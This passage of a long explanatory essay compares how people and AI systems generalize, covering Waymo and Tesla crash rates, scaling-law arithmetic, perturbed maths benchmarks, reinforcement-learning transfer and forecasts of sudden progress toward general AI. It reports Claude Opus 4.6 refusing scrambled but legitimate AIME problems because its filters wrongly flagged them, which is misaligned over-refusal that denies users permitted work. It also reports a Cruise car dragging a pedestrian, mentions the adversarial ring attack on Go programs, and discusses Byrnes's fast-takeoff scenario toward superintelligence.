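Patel's estimate fits Tesla, but Waymo's real driving amounts to only about 100 times a teenager's waking life. Waymo also trains its software on billions of simulated miles inside a world model, and counting three billion of those would raise that ratio to more than 1,000. Knoche and Byrnes disagreed over whether imagined practice in games should count, and the same question applies to these simulated miles.

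None of these totals measures how much data a car needs to learn to drive. Waymo's figure covers only trips without a human driver, so its cars could already drive before they logged any of those miles. Tesla's total grows whenever customers use the system, whether or not the added miles still improve the software.

### How well a beginner drives

The 30-hour figure leaves out most of what people learn about driving. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, reports that American drivers aged 16 to 19 crash more than four times as often per mile as drivers aged 20 and older. Their rate of fatal crashes is about three times as high, and their risk is greatest in the first months after they get a license. The AAA Foundation's *Rates of Motor Vehicle Crashes, Injuries, and Deaths* found in 2014–15 data that drivers in their sixties were the safest by most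 measures.

Immaturity explains part of this difference, so the decline in crashes isn't due only to practice. Still, someone who starts at 16 and drives 10,000 miles a year will have driven 40,000 miles by age 20, or more than 1,300 hours at 30 miles per hour. A person needs roughly thirty hours to reach a beginner's level, and it makes little sense to compare that with the mileage of a system that developers want to be safer than an experienced adult.

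### Experience, algorithms and the computer in the car

Byrnes argues that no known general algorithm could learn to drive in 30 hours, even if it first had a teenager's years of other experience. If one existed, he says, somebody would have used it, because that would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done. He rejects two possible objections, that the resulting network would be too big for a car's computer and that training it would cost too much.

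Knoche thinks the size of the network is a major factor. The computer in Tesla's Hardware 4 cars has 16 gigabytes of memory. If each weight takes up four bits, it can hold at most

$$\frac{16 \times 10^9 \times 8\ \text{bits}}{4\ \text{bits per weight}} = 32\ \text{billion weights}$$

and the rest of the driving software needs some of that space. The brain has about 4,700 times as many synapses. Knoche argues that developers have to make up for such a small network with enormous mileage, and that its size limits how reliable the car can become. He doesn't blame a missing world model, because both companies already train their software inside one.

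This explanation has some weaknesses. If Patel is right that unlimited size would cut the data requirement only about tenfold, size accounts for about one of the three or four orders of magnitude. The comparison also counts the whole brain, but driving probably uses only part of it, since people can hold a conversation while they drive. The car's memory limits only the network that runs in the car. Developers could train a much larger network in a data center and then use it to teach a small one, and Knoche notes that a trained model can be much smaller than the system that produced it.

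Knoche also guesses there is a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2, with more than 1,000 times the memory of Tesla's computer, could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. If he means two years without a break, that is 17,500 hours, which is nearly 600 times the teenager's practice but only a fifth of the teenager's waking life. So even if he is right, the system would have learned to drive mostly by driving, whereas Byrnes is asking for transfer from other experience, with very little practice on the road.

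Neither of them cites an attempt to train a car this way, so Byrnes argues from the lack of a success rather than from a failed experiment. In robotics, even π0.5 needed 400 hours of demonstrations in homes on top of its other training data.

### Crashes per million miles

Crash rates for self-driving cars and human drivers are hard to compare fairly because self-driving car companies have had to report even trivial bumps to the federal government, while people leave about half of their crashes unreported. To make the comparison fairer, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in the IIHS study *Rise of the machines*, read the reports on 736 crashes of self-driving cars from 2021 to 2024 and kept only the 22% that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. These included 64 crashes of Waymo cars without a human driver, in about 50 million miles. The researchers judged that the Waymo car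 was not the main cause in 54 of them.

That gives Waymo 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for people on similar roads in the same places. Waymo's rate is 68% lower, with an uncertainty range of 60% to 75%. The table shows these rates alongside Waymo's own per-million-mile figures, which run through June 2026 and cover only crashes with a reported injury.

| | Waymo, reportable crashes (IIHS) | People | Waymo, injury crashes (Waymo) | People |
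|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.10 | 4.63 | 0.56 | 1.95 |
| San Francisco | 1.56 | 2.40 | 0.67 | 6.71 |
| Los Angeles | 1.16 | 4.01 | 0.86 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 3.60 | 3.48 | 0.52 | 3.25 |
| Atlanta | | | 0.81 | 6.44 |
| All | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.67 | 3.77 |

The two human figures for San Francisco were calculated differently, which is why the rate of injury crashes in one is higher than the rate of all crashes in the other. Teoh and colleagues count crashes recorded by police across the whole urban area and find 1.27 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo adds an estimate for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the busy districts where its cars drive. Both approaches are defensible, and Waymo's cars do better than human drivers under either, but how much better depends heavily on the benchmark.

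Waymo's lead over beginners is even larger. If teenagers in these cities crash four times as often as the average driver, they have about 16 crashes per million miles, more than 12 times Waymo's rate. Even drivers in their sixties, the safest age group, crash more often than Waymo, at 2.41 crashes per million miles, according to the AAA Foundation rate quoted in ConsumerAffairs' *Teen driving statistics 2026* (2026). That figure is older and national, but it includes freeways, which usually have fewer crashes per mile than the city streets in the Waymo data.

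A lower crash rate doesn't have to come from better generalization. Teoh told Claims Journal (2026) that Waymo's cars don't get distracted or drunk and, as far as the researchers know, don't speed. A system that avoided only those lapses could crash less often than the average driver even if it understood unfamiliar situations less well. Waymo has compared its software with a sober, attentive driver, but only in studies of how well each avoids a collision. The crash rate of such drivers can't be calculated because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) add that the crash-rate comparison sets cars with expensive sensors against human-driven cars that include old ones.

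Injury rates also favor Waymo because many of its cars are empty. About half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS study had nobody inside when they crashed. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that nearly half of Waymo's recent miles in California were driven without a passenger. This doesn't affect the 68% difference, which includes crashes without injuries.

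Tesla's record is much harder to judge. Electrek reports the company's claim of one major collision per 5.3 million miles with supervised FSD, compared with one per 660,000 miles for the average American driver. Experts object that Tesla counts crashes differently from the government data it uses for comparison. Tesla prefers to compare FSD with manually driven Teslas, which avoids that problem. In either comparison, though, the FSD figure reflects a driver and a computer working together, because a person still watches the road and chooses when to turn the system on.

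Tesla reported 14 crashes involving its robotaxis in Austin over roughly 800,000 miles, which Electrek calls about four times the human rate. That may be too harsh, because if only 22% of those crashes were serious enough for a person to call the police, as in the IIHS study, the rate would be about 3.9 per million miles, close to the human one. The true share is probably higher, because the government stopped requiring reports of many trivial incidents in June 2025. But Tesla's cars have driven about 50 times as far as Waymo's without establishing a comparable safety record, so mileage alone doesn't determine how well a car drives.

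### Moving to a new city

Austin shows how little the first months in a city can reveal. The IIHS study found that Waymo crashed slightly more often than people there, but this was based on two crashes in about 560,000 miles. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin, with 84% fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark.

Waymo (2026) added Atlanta to its safety analysis in June. In the first 8.6 million miles there, its cars had about 7 injury crashes, while human drivers would have had about 56 over the same distance. The evidence on serious injuries is much weaker. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quotes the company as saying that a typical driver would have had about 1.2 serious crashes over the miles it had covered by March, while Waymo had none. An average driver would also have had none about 30% of the time.

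Waymo's driving transfers to new cities, but only after local preparation. According to El Español, people first drive the cars around a new city to map it, and specialists then test them before the service opens. Waymo plans to reach Madrid in 2027 and Toronto in 2028. In the earlier formula, *n* + *km*, the preparation for each new city is *m*, and Waymo's safety data don't show how large *m* is or whether it is shrinking. Someone who learned to drive in Phoenix can drive a rental car out of Atlanta's airport the same day, though probably less safely than a local driver.

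The five cities also have a lot in common, including little snow. The published comparisons leave out freeways, and Teoh and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to places where Waymo has not yet operated.

### Roadworks and other rare events

In May 2026, Waymo suspended its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to fix how its cars drove around construction sites. Tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026) reports that federal data showed no Waymo incidents in Phoenix related to freeway construction. A weakness serious enough to stop the service therefore didn't appear in the city's crash statistics. According to Infobae, Phil Koopman, an autonomous vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, says aggregate safety figures can understate unusual cases, traffic jams and minor incidents.

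In 2023, another vehicle knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car then dragged the pedestrian, probably adding to the injuries, and Cruise stopped its driverless service that October. Few human drivers have practiced for that situation, but most would know not to keep moving with a person under the car.

Average crash rates can hide problems like these. Suppose a car always crashes in a situation that comes up once every 10 million miles. That adds only 0.1 crashes per million miles, which is small compared with the gap between 1.28 and 4.06. Similarly, KataGo's blind spot for rings of stones barely hurt its results in ordinary games because those rings rarely came up.

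A fleet can also do well in rare situations without generalizing the way a person does. Suppose an event happens once in a million miles. A person who drives 850,000 miles in a lifetime, the average that Infobae cites, will probably meet it once or never, and has to manage without practice. Waymo's cars drive more than 4 million miles a week, so they will meet it about four times a week. The event is out-of-distribution for the person but ordinary training data for the fleet, and when developers fix a problem, they can update all of the roughly 4,000 cars. Waymo's *m* can therefore be large, because the fleet has to learn each situation only once for all its cars, while a person's *m* has to be close to zero.

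Waymo's cars can also get help from remote staff, so a car that handles an unusual situation may not have done so on its own. Crash rates don't show how well the software generalizes. To measure that, researchers would need to know which situations were missing from its training, what the car did the first time it encountered one, and whether a person helped.

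## Whether scaling improves generalization or widens the training data

Waymo can drive more miles until a rare event is no longer new to its system, and other AI developers can do much the same by adding training data. A rising score could therefore mean that AI systems have become better at handling new situations, or that their training has become so broad that fewer situations are new to them. In the formula *n* + *km*, better generalization lowers *m*, the number of examples each new situation requires, while broader training lowers *k*, the number of situations that are still new.

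### The nine cases compared

| Case | What was held constant | Who leads now | Trend | Likely source of AI's gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar video games | The game and, in some tests, the playing time | People in varied commercial games (against 2025 models); nearly even in simple block games | Narrowing | Pretraining and reasoning; world models on Atari |
| Object recognition | The pictures and the question | The best networks on new distortions; probably people on adversarial images | Reversed since 2018 | Broader data, but not only that |
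| New combinations of words | The study examples | Even within the practiced family of languages; probably people outside it | Unclear for current models | Practice on many invented languages |
| Inferences from new facts | The facts, and how well learners remembered them | People, against fine-tuned models | Narrowing | Facts in the prompt; reasoning before answering |
| ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 | The examples of each rule | The best models | Reversed by mid-2026 | Computation at test time and practice on similar puzzles |
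| ARC-AGI-3 | The games, without instructions | The best models | From under 1% to about 100% in eight months | Memory between moves; possibly practice |
| Go | The rules of the game | Programs in ordinary play; almost certainly people against the ring attack | Defenses helped but didn't hold (last tested on a 2024 version) | Added positions and deeper search |
| Motor skills and robots | The robot, task and time limit | Even at folding shirts; people at most unfamiliar tasks | Narrowing | Varied demonstrations and pretraining |
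| Driving | The city and, roughly, the kind of crash | Waymo on crash rate; probably people at entering a new city unprepared | Waymo is expanding | Real and simulated miles, plus local mapping |

People and AI systems got the same examples to learn from in only three rows of the table: the invented languages, the new facts, and ARC-AGI-1 and 2. Even there, nobody could equalize what they had learned beforehand. The table therefore shows where AI systems perform as well as people, but not whether they generalize as well from the same experience.

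AI has improved fastest where developers can easily generate practice material or where a system can check its own answers. Both are true of Go, but Go programs still lost to the ring attack, so plenty of practice isn't enough without the right kind of variety.

### What would separate the explanations

Patel doubts that AI developers have made much progress on sample efficiency. He thinks they have mainly "dramatically widened and improved the data distribution".

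But broader data can also improve generalization. A network trained on repainted photos learned to rely on shape, and then performed better on images with kinds of noise that weren't in its training data. So showing that a gain came from broader data doesn't prove Patel right. We also need to know whether the gain extends beyond what the new data cover.

Researchers can test whether scaling improves generalization or widens the training data by giving a model tasks that people wrote after its training ended. The model can't have seen those tasks, but it may have practiced on very similar ones, which is the concern about ARC-AGI-3.

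A stricter test measures how far each task is from the training data. Researchers have to know everything in that data to do this, so they can usually run the test only on small models they train themselves.

Researchers can also train networks of different sizes on the same data. If the larger networks do better on new tasks, broader data can't be the reason. But larger networks will usually do better on familiar tasks too, so the comparison needs a correction like effective robustness.

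Two recent models on ARC Prize's list show why this correction matters. Inkling 2 Small scores 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. Inkling 2 Mini, presumably a smaller model from the same family, scores 84.5% and 49.3%. Small therefore leads by 12 points on the first test and 32 on the second, but Mini's 84.5% left less room for a large lead on the first. On the log-odds scale, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) where *p* is the share of puzzles solved, which allows for this, the leads are 1.6 and 1.5. These nearly equal leads give little sign that size helps more with harder puzzles. The larger model may be better overall, and outsiders don't know whether the two were trained on the same data.

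### What unlimited size would save

Patel's argument that size can't close the gap in sample efficiency rests on a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, often called the Chinchilla scaling law:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^a} + \frac{B}{D^b}$$

*L* is a language model's average error in predicting the next token, *N* is its number of weights, and *D* is the number of tokens it trains on. *E* is the error that would remain with unlimited weights and data. Researchers estimate the constants from many training runs.

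Training takes computation roughly in proportion to *N* × *D*. With a fixed budget, the error is lowest when a small percentage increase in *N* would help exactly as much as the same percentage increase in *D*:

$$a\,\frac{A}{N^a} = b\,\frac{B}{D^b}, \quad \text{so} \quad \frac{A}{N^a} = \frac{b}{a}\cdot\frac{B}{D^b}$$

Now suppose the network becomes infinitely large. The term with *N* disappears, and a smaller dataset, *D′*, can give the same error as before:

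$$\frac{B}{D'^{\,b}} = \frac{A}{N^a} + \frac{B}{D^b} = \left(1 + \frac{b}{a}\right)\frac{B}{D^b}, \quad \text{so} \quad \frac{D}{D'} = \left(1 + \frac{b}{a}\right)^{1/b}$$

With the published values, *a* = 0.34 and *b* = 0.28, the data needed falls by a factor of about 8.5, which Patel rounds to 10. A model that needed 40 trillion tokens would then need 4.7 trillion, still more than 10,000 times what a well-read 20-year-old has encountered.

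The published constants were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from a chart and found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. Their corrected values, *a* = 0.3478 and *b* = 0.3658, reduce the saving to about 7.1.

The formula also assumes that size and data reduce the error independently. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that this makes its predictions worse when a model is very large for its data or very small. They fit a formula that raises the sum of the two terms to a power, *k*:

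$$L = E + \left(\frac{A}{N^a} + \frac{B}{D^b}\right)^k$$

This doesn't change the calculation, because two models have the same error whenever the sums in the brackets are equal. The constants Videau and colleagues found for their two main sets of training runs give savings of 2.6 to 8.6. The older formula, fitted to the same runs, gives 4.3 to 14. So Patel was right that different constants wouldn't change the conclusion much.

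His starting point matters more. The calculation begins with the best balance of size and data, but developers often train smaller models on extra data because they are cheaper to run. With the corrected constants, a model trained on ten times the balanced amount could cut its data use by a factor of about 29. That is far less than the factor of thousands to millions that Patel thinks separates models from people.

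An infinitely large network is also well outside the range where anyone has tested the formula. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the formula fit badly for five models with very little data for their size. These models had unusually high errors, so simply enlarging a network might save even less data than the formula predicts.

Better training methods could further reduce the data models need. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) studies how to train on a fixed amount of text with unlimited computation. It combines larger networks, repeated passes through the text, stronger measures against memorization, and averaging over several networks. With 200 million tokens, this combination is an estimated 5.17 times as data-efficient as the baseline. The same methods also improved results on benchmark tasks, including a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency when models were trained further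 on mathematical text.

Except for the benchmark results, these figures measure error on text similar to the training text. Two language models with the same *L* could still perform very differently after a shift in the data, as the two cow and camel classifiers did. Patel's calculation supports the premise that people need fewer examples, but it can't show that they generalize better.

### Changing the problems

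A model might solve a well-known mathematics problem by reasoning or by remembering the answer. Researchers can test which by changing the problem. According to *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), such tests go back at least to 2021 and have repeatedly shown large drops in accuracy. Some tests change only the numbers, while others change the problem so that the original method no longer works. A drop on the second kind is harder to interpret because the new problem may also be more difficult.

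In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) scrambled the text of problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students, but kept the mathematics the same. They changed the problems in 13 ways, such as reversing the order of the words, mixing two problems together word by word, or defining some words to mean their opposites. When a change needed decoding, they told the models exactly how to undo it.

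GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by an average of 3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 8%. Two smaller open models, Nemotron-7B and Qwen3-30B, lost 53% and 47%, although both did well on the original problems. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, but mostly because it refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters wrongly flagged the scrambled text as an attempt to get around its rules.

Even the stronger models did worse on some text layouts. On the 2024 problems, Gemini got 99% when the text ran left to right on one line and right to left on the next, but 65% when it ran down one column and up the next.

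These results suggest that the best models of early 2026 weren't just reciting remembered answers. They show less about how the models compare with people, because Golikov and colleagues assumed without testing that people could decode the text with pen and paper. The open models were also limited to 32,000 tokens per answer, and running out counted as a failure, so some might have decoded the text with a higher limit.

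*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) criticizes tests that change questions in ways few users ever would, such as writing them in vertical zigzags, and calls for more natural changes. It also cites a 2025 study in which one kind of change, applied at increasing strength, lowered accuracy by up to 51.55%. The *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) uses more natural changes on olympiad-style problems, such as rephrasing them, renaming the variables or adding irrelevant facts. It gives examples of frontier models that still lose accuracy, but selected examples don't show how often this happens.

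### Programs at a known distance from training

Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, built a test where they knew all of the models' training data. They listed about 7 million short arithmetic programs, each turning one number, *x*, into another using up to six operations, such as addition, multiplication, sine and square root. They gave a small transformer 1,000 input-output pairs, and it had to write a program that turned each input into its output.

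The researchers placed the programs on two maps. The first puts programs with similarly structured code close together, and the second does the same for programs with similarly shaped graphs. For each map, they trained models on programs from the central region and tested them on new programs inside and outside that region.

| What was unfamiliar | Solved inside the training region | Solved outside it |
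|---|---|---|
| The shape of the graph | 13.1% | 13.1% |
| The structure of the code | 18.8% | 13.0% |

The models could use familiar kinds of code to produce unfamiliar behavior, but they had more trouble writing unfamiliar kinds of code. Similarly, networks in the compositional tests could combine familiar pieces but struggled with new rules.

Broader training helped when the researchers changed how often different kinds of program appeared. A model trained on an even mix of graph shapes solved 30.5% of new programs from that mix, but only about 10% from the other two mixes. A model trained on programs that varied in both shape and structure solved about 19% of new programs from all three mixes. Both models trained on a million programs, so the difference came from how varied the programs were rather than how many there were.

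Larger networks also did better with the same amount of data, which supports the view that scale does more than widen what the training data covers. But success grew only with the logarithm of computation, so if a tenfold increase added five percentage points, the next five would take another tenfold increase. The gap in success between familiar and unfamiliar code structures also widened as the networks grew.

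Voigt and colleagues found that, after a shift, the problems the models solved were mostly close to their training examples. They interpret this as a kind of approximate retrieval rather than composition from basic principles. That interpretation may be too strong, since unusual programs could be harder for any solver. The networks were also tiny, with at most eight layers, and couldn't reason before answering. The study is the clearest test here of how distance from training data affects performance, but it doesn't establish a limit for large reasoning models.

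### Whether reinforcement learning transfers

Much of the recent progress in reasoning comes from reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. If Patel is right, each new skill should need its own problems. But the training should also improve other skills if it teaches general habits, such as checking one's work.

Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, trained small language models on easier puzzles and tested them on harder ones of the same type. In one set, the training puzzles were arithmetic problems with one to five steps, and the test problems had up to 18. On problems with at least 11 steps, reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of a Llama model with 3 billion weights from 44% to 87%. The accuracy of a version with 1 billion weights rose from 3% to 27%, although it scored at least 90% on problems of the lengths it was trained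 on.

Fine-tuning on worked solutions was less reliable and sometimes made the models worse at the harder puzzles than before training. Mordig and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning taught the models to copy particular solutions, while reinforcement learning encouraged them to search for one. The order of the problems made no consistent difference to these models, the largest of which had only 9 billion weights, although people often learn better by progressing gradually from easy to hard.

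*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) examines transfer between four subjects, a bigger change than moving to harder versions of the same kind of puzzle. For each pair, it calculates a level of accuracy that a model trained in one subject is mathematically guaranteed to reach in the other. Training raised this guarantee in nine of the 12 cases. Mathematics transferred best and raised the guarantee for general reasoning by 25.9 points, while training on database queries was the worst preparation for mathematics. A guarantee can rise by more or less than accuracy itself, so these numbers don't measure exactly how much the models improved.

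*Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) also found that transfer depends heavily on the subject a model trains on. Reinforcement learning clearly teaches some things that carry over, but training on one subject doesn't reliably improve the rest, so the evidence fits neither extreme. *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) observes that open research usually trains models on one subject and reports gains in that subject. Most of it therefore can't show how far the benefits reach.

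### What developers pay for

Patel also uses the size of the market for expert data to argue that models need separate training for each skill. He says the companies that supply expert examples and practice environments earn billions of dollars a year, and he expects them to earn tens of billions soon.

Patel also cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open models trail the best closed ones by only four months. Competitors can collect a leading model's answers through its public interface and train on them, but they can't copy its design or training methods that way. He infers that data drives most of the progress. The short lag is consistent with this, but competitors can also learn methods from published research and the people they hire.

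In *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, Andrew Ng describes the same work from a developer's perspective. To improve a model in a particular area of health care or finance, a team may have to find or generate a lot of data, remove duplicates and poor text, and paraphrase what remains. To teach it to use a web browser, the team may build many simulated environments for it to practice in. Ng thinks people generalize to far more tasks than models do, from much less practice. He still expects this piecemeal work, and the limited generalization that models do have, to keep progress rapid.

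But spending is a poor measure of generalization. If models generalized better, each expert example would improve more tasks and be worth more to developers, who might then spend more. A better measure would be how many expert examples successive models need to reach the same level in a new field. If that number fell for fields that earlier training didn't cover, *m* would be falling as well as *k*.

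### Gwern's proposal for very large networks

Patel's calculation assumes that a larger network trains in the usual way. Gwern suggests that different training could make very large networks generalize as people do. He thinks ordinary training leads a network to the nearest solution that fits its data, which is often a mixture of memorized facts and shortcuts. A more general solution may exist but require very different weights.

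Small networks sometimes find a solution that generalizes through a process called grokking. A network learning simple arithmetic soon gets every training problem right but nearly every new one wrong. If training continues long enough, with a penalty that keeps the weights small, the network may gradually switch to a method that works on new problems too.

Gwern wants to produce this effect across many skills at once:

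1. Build a network with more than 10 trillion weights, and possibly more than 100 trillion.
2. Train it on about 100 million words, chosen for quality and variety so that memorizing one passage helps little with the next.
3. Repeatedly raise and lower the learning rate, which controls how much the weights change at each step. Large changes push the network out of its current solution, and small ones refine the next.

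He expects such a network to remember few details and do badly on ordinary benchmarks for much of its training. It should then improve on many difficult tasks at about the same time and resist adversarial examples. He compares this to children, who forget most of their early years and often develop in spurts.

Nobody has tested the full proposal, and Gwern says there is essentially no research on language models with more than 10 trillion weights. The evidence for grokking comes mostly from tiny networks on narrow tasks. The idea would be hard to disprove at full scale, because a failed run could look the same as one that stopped too early. The data savings in *Pre-training under infinite compute* fit Gwern's emphasis on large networks and strong measures against memorization, but they are much smaller than the human advantage he wants to explain.

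He proposes cheaper tests first. Researchers could set aside the hardest 0.1% of arithmetic problems and train networks of several sizes, some the usual way and some with his method. He would check whether his method makes errors on the hard problems fall faster as the networks grow, even if its average score is worse at first. Another test could check whether an unusual learning-rate schedule protects a small image network from adversarial images, which most theories give no reason to expect.

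If the method worked, people's low need for data and their robustness might have a common cause. Developers could then improve both together, instead of building a model that needs less data but is still brittle.

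## Whether the gap implies a sudden path to general AI

If one change in training made AI systems both data-efficient and robust, as Gwern hopes, AI could improve very quickly. Some researchers expect something like this on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly anything a capable person can. Others also think people generalize better than AI does, but expect AGI to arrive slowly, or not for decades. The two groups disagree mostly about premises that comparing people with AI systems can't settle.

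### From a gap to a jump

It is easy to run three claims together:

1. People generalize better than AI systems.
2. The difference is one of kind, so improving current methods won't remove it.
3. Closing the gap would be abrupt, taking AI from unimpressive to better than people at almost everything within a year or two.

The nine cases mainly concern the first claim and give it mixed support. The second claim needs evidence that current methods will fall short no matter how far developers push them. Patel's calculation that unlimited model size would reduce the data needed by only about a factor of ten is some evidence for this, but it assumes that the training method stays the same.

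Even a difference in kind would make the change abrupt only if three other things were true, and a human lead in generalization doesn't establish any of them. First, AI would have to be missing a single ingredient, because several separate discoveries would probably arrive at different times. Second, partial versions of that ingredient would have to be nearly worthless, since otherwise companies would sell them and everyone would see the rest coming. Third, the finished method would have to run without enormous new data centers, or it would spread only as fast as companies could build them.

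"Sudden" is also different from "soon". AGI could arrive abruptly in 30 years or gradually over the next five.

### One undiscovered method

Byrnes accepts all three premises. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that language models lack. His evidence is the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, which he describes as a more or less uniform learning system that starts out random. Its design has to fit in a small genome, and evolution had little time to change it after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet the same design enabled humans to invent farming, computers and rockets.

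Byrnes thinks developers make up for the missing core with huge amounts of computation and separate engineering for each application. An AGI, in his view, would not need that separate engineering. People can learn to operate a new kind of robot without anyone redesigning their brains, and he expects one AGI design to work out robotics or industrial design in the same way.

His estimates are far from the usual ones:

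- Training a human-level system from scratch would take something like one gaming GPU, a graphics chip that people buy for home computers. That is a thousandth of the computation that went into language models in 2022.
- Going from a method that looks irrelevant to superintelligence, AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field, would take 0 to 30 person-years of research. He contrasts this with the millions of person-years in *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast.
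- In calendar time, that step would take at most about two years, and possibly no time at all if a single training run covered the whole distance.

Byrnes argues that partial versions of a brain-like system would attract little attention because language models would do everything better until the system was nearly finished. Language models became useful quickly by imitating human text, while a brain-like system would have to build up its understanding from nothing, as AlphaZero did with board games. Any obstacle that could keep it from superintelligence would already have kept it from doing useful intellectual work. Similarly, AlphaZero's developers had to do a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human and very little to go beyond it.

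AI doesn't have to improve itself for this to happen. Byrnes uses a rough formula from the philosopher Nick Bostrom:

$$\text{rate of change of intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimization power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimization power is the effort going into improving AI, and recalcitrance is how hard AI is to improve. Forecasts like *AI 2027* predict rapid change because AI systems will do more and more of the research, which increases optimization power. Byrnes expects recalcitrance to be very low once somebody finds the right method.

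### How well the argument holds

The cortex shows that a learning system with human abilities is possible, but it is weaker evidence that partial versions would be useless. Simpler brains were useful to animals for hundreds of millions of years, although a company might not pay for a system with a mouse's abilities. Byrnes acknowledges that an early version might make money in robotics. Since robots still struggle with most unfamiliar tasks, even a modest improvement could be valuable and would give some warning of general AI.

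A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* also objects that a simple method can take a long time to find and get working. Byrnes concedes that major breakthroughs rarely stay undiscovered when there is so much money to be made, but he lists exceptions, including Bitcoin and wheels on suitcases. He also says the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical conjecture with a million-dollar prize, might have an elegant solution nobody has found.

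The AI researcher Paul Christiano has argued that AI's other advantages, such as speed and the ability to copy itself, should make up for its weaknesses before it matches people in every way. Its abilities would then grow more smoothly. Byrnes replies that something would have to hold the new method back for years after it became impressive, and he can't see what that would be. Poor reliability is one candidate. Self-driving cars could handle most trips long before they could do without a human driver, and a new learning method might work impressively most of the time for years before it could do without human supervision.

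Byrnes told Knoche that his estimate of one gaming GPU comes mainly from his guess about how much computation the brain performs, not from how little data people need. The estimate therefore has little to do with how well people generalize. Knoche thinks training would take at least a thousand times more computation than the best consumer chip could provide. Known ways of saving data usually require extra computation for each example, for instance to plan or imagine what would happen next.

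A better method can sometimes save both data and computation. Knoche describes an experiment in which a language model first practiced on artificial grid patterns, each produced by a hidden rule, and then learned from ordinary text about 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast. This saving is still far smaller than a factor of a thousand.

### Six unsolved problems

Yarrow Bouchard, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, also thinks current AI lacks something fundamental, but concludes that AGI is probably far away. Bouchard lists six research problems: planning tasks that contain smaller tasks, learning continually, learning from video, needing less data, generalizing, and being reliable. Because language models have, in Bouchard's view, made no progress on any of them, Bouchard considers AGI very unlikely within five to ten years and says nobody can tell whether it will take 30 years or 120.

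Knoche at first called Byrnes's and Bouchard's conclusions nearly opposite, but changed the wording after Byrnes objected that they sounded compatible to him. Byrnes guesses that AGI is probably 5 to 25 years away, which overlaps with Bouchard's forecast. Byrnes and Bouchard disagree more about what would happen after the missing discovery than about when someone will make it.

Needing several discoveries does make a long wait more likely. If each of the six problems had a 70% chance of a solution within ten years, independently of the others, the chance of solving all six would be

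$$0.7^6 \approx 12\%$$

But the problems probably aren't independent. A system that generalized better would also need less data and make fewer strange mistakes, so one advance might solve three of them.

The claim of no progress is also hard to defend now. Robots can tidy homes that weren't in their training data, and reasoning models learn simple block games in about as few steps as people do. Continual learning is a better example of an open problem, since developers still usually freeze a model's weights before releasing it.

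*New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, makes the more general objection that even if language models can't become AGI, the next approach may not have to start from the beginning. The post lists landmarks on the way to current models, including the multilayer neural network (1967), modern deep learning (2010), the transformer (2017), chatbots trained on human feedback (2022) and step-by-step reasoning (2024). A new approach might take two years if it differs from today's models as much as reasoning models did from chatbots, or decades if it differs as much as deep learning did from its predecessors.

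The shrinking intervals in this list are weak evidence that the next step will be quick, because people tend to see advances they have just lived through as landmarks. But the list does show that knowing AGI needs a new paradigm would reveal little about when it will arrive, unless we also knew how new the paradigm had to be.

One commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* sees no reason to expect a much better approach in the next five or ten years, since neuroscientists have studied the brain for a long time without finding its main algorithm. Another replies that researchers have only recently been able to afford training runs with about as much computation as a brain performs in a lifetime. If the right method works only at that scale, earlier failures to find it are weaker evidence that it won't be found soon.

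### Several familiar parts

Knoche expects the remaining gap to close through world models, better reward signals, replay of past experience, artificial data and continual learning. Most of these exist in some form, and he thinks the hard part will be combining them and making them work in open-ended situations. Because each one requires computation, they would arrive unevenly. For example, AI might write code better than any person well before it had a lasting memory of its own experiences.

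On this view, AI can also transform the economy without closing the gap. Even if a model needs 100 times as much data as a person to learn a job, the developer pays for that training once and can then run thousands of copies.

Progress could still be sudden even if general AI needs several separate parts, because some parts are useful only together. Better memory alone nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. If the last missing part of a general system were as limiting as memory was here, adding it could have a large effect even though every part was familiar.

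### A new principle, released gradually

Sutskever agrees with Byrnes that something basic is missing. He told Patel that a hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but wouldn't transform everything, and that current methods will "go some distance and then peter out". He believes human learning points to an undiscovered principle of machine learning, but he won't discuss his ideas about it publicly, so outsiders can't assess them. He forecasts a system that learns as well as a person in 5 to 20 years.

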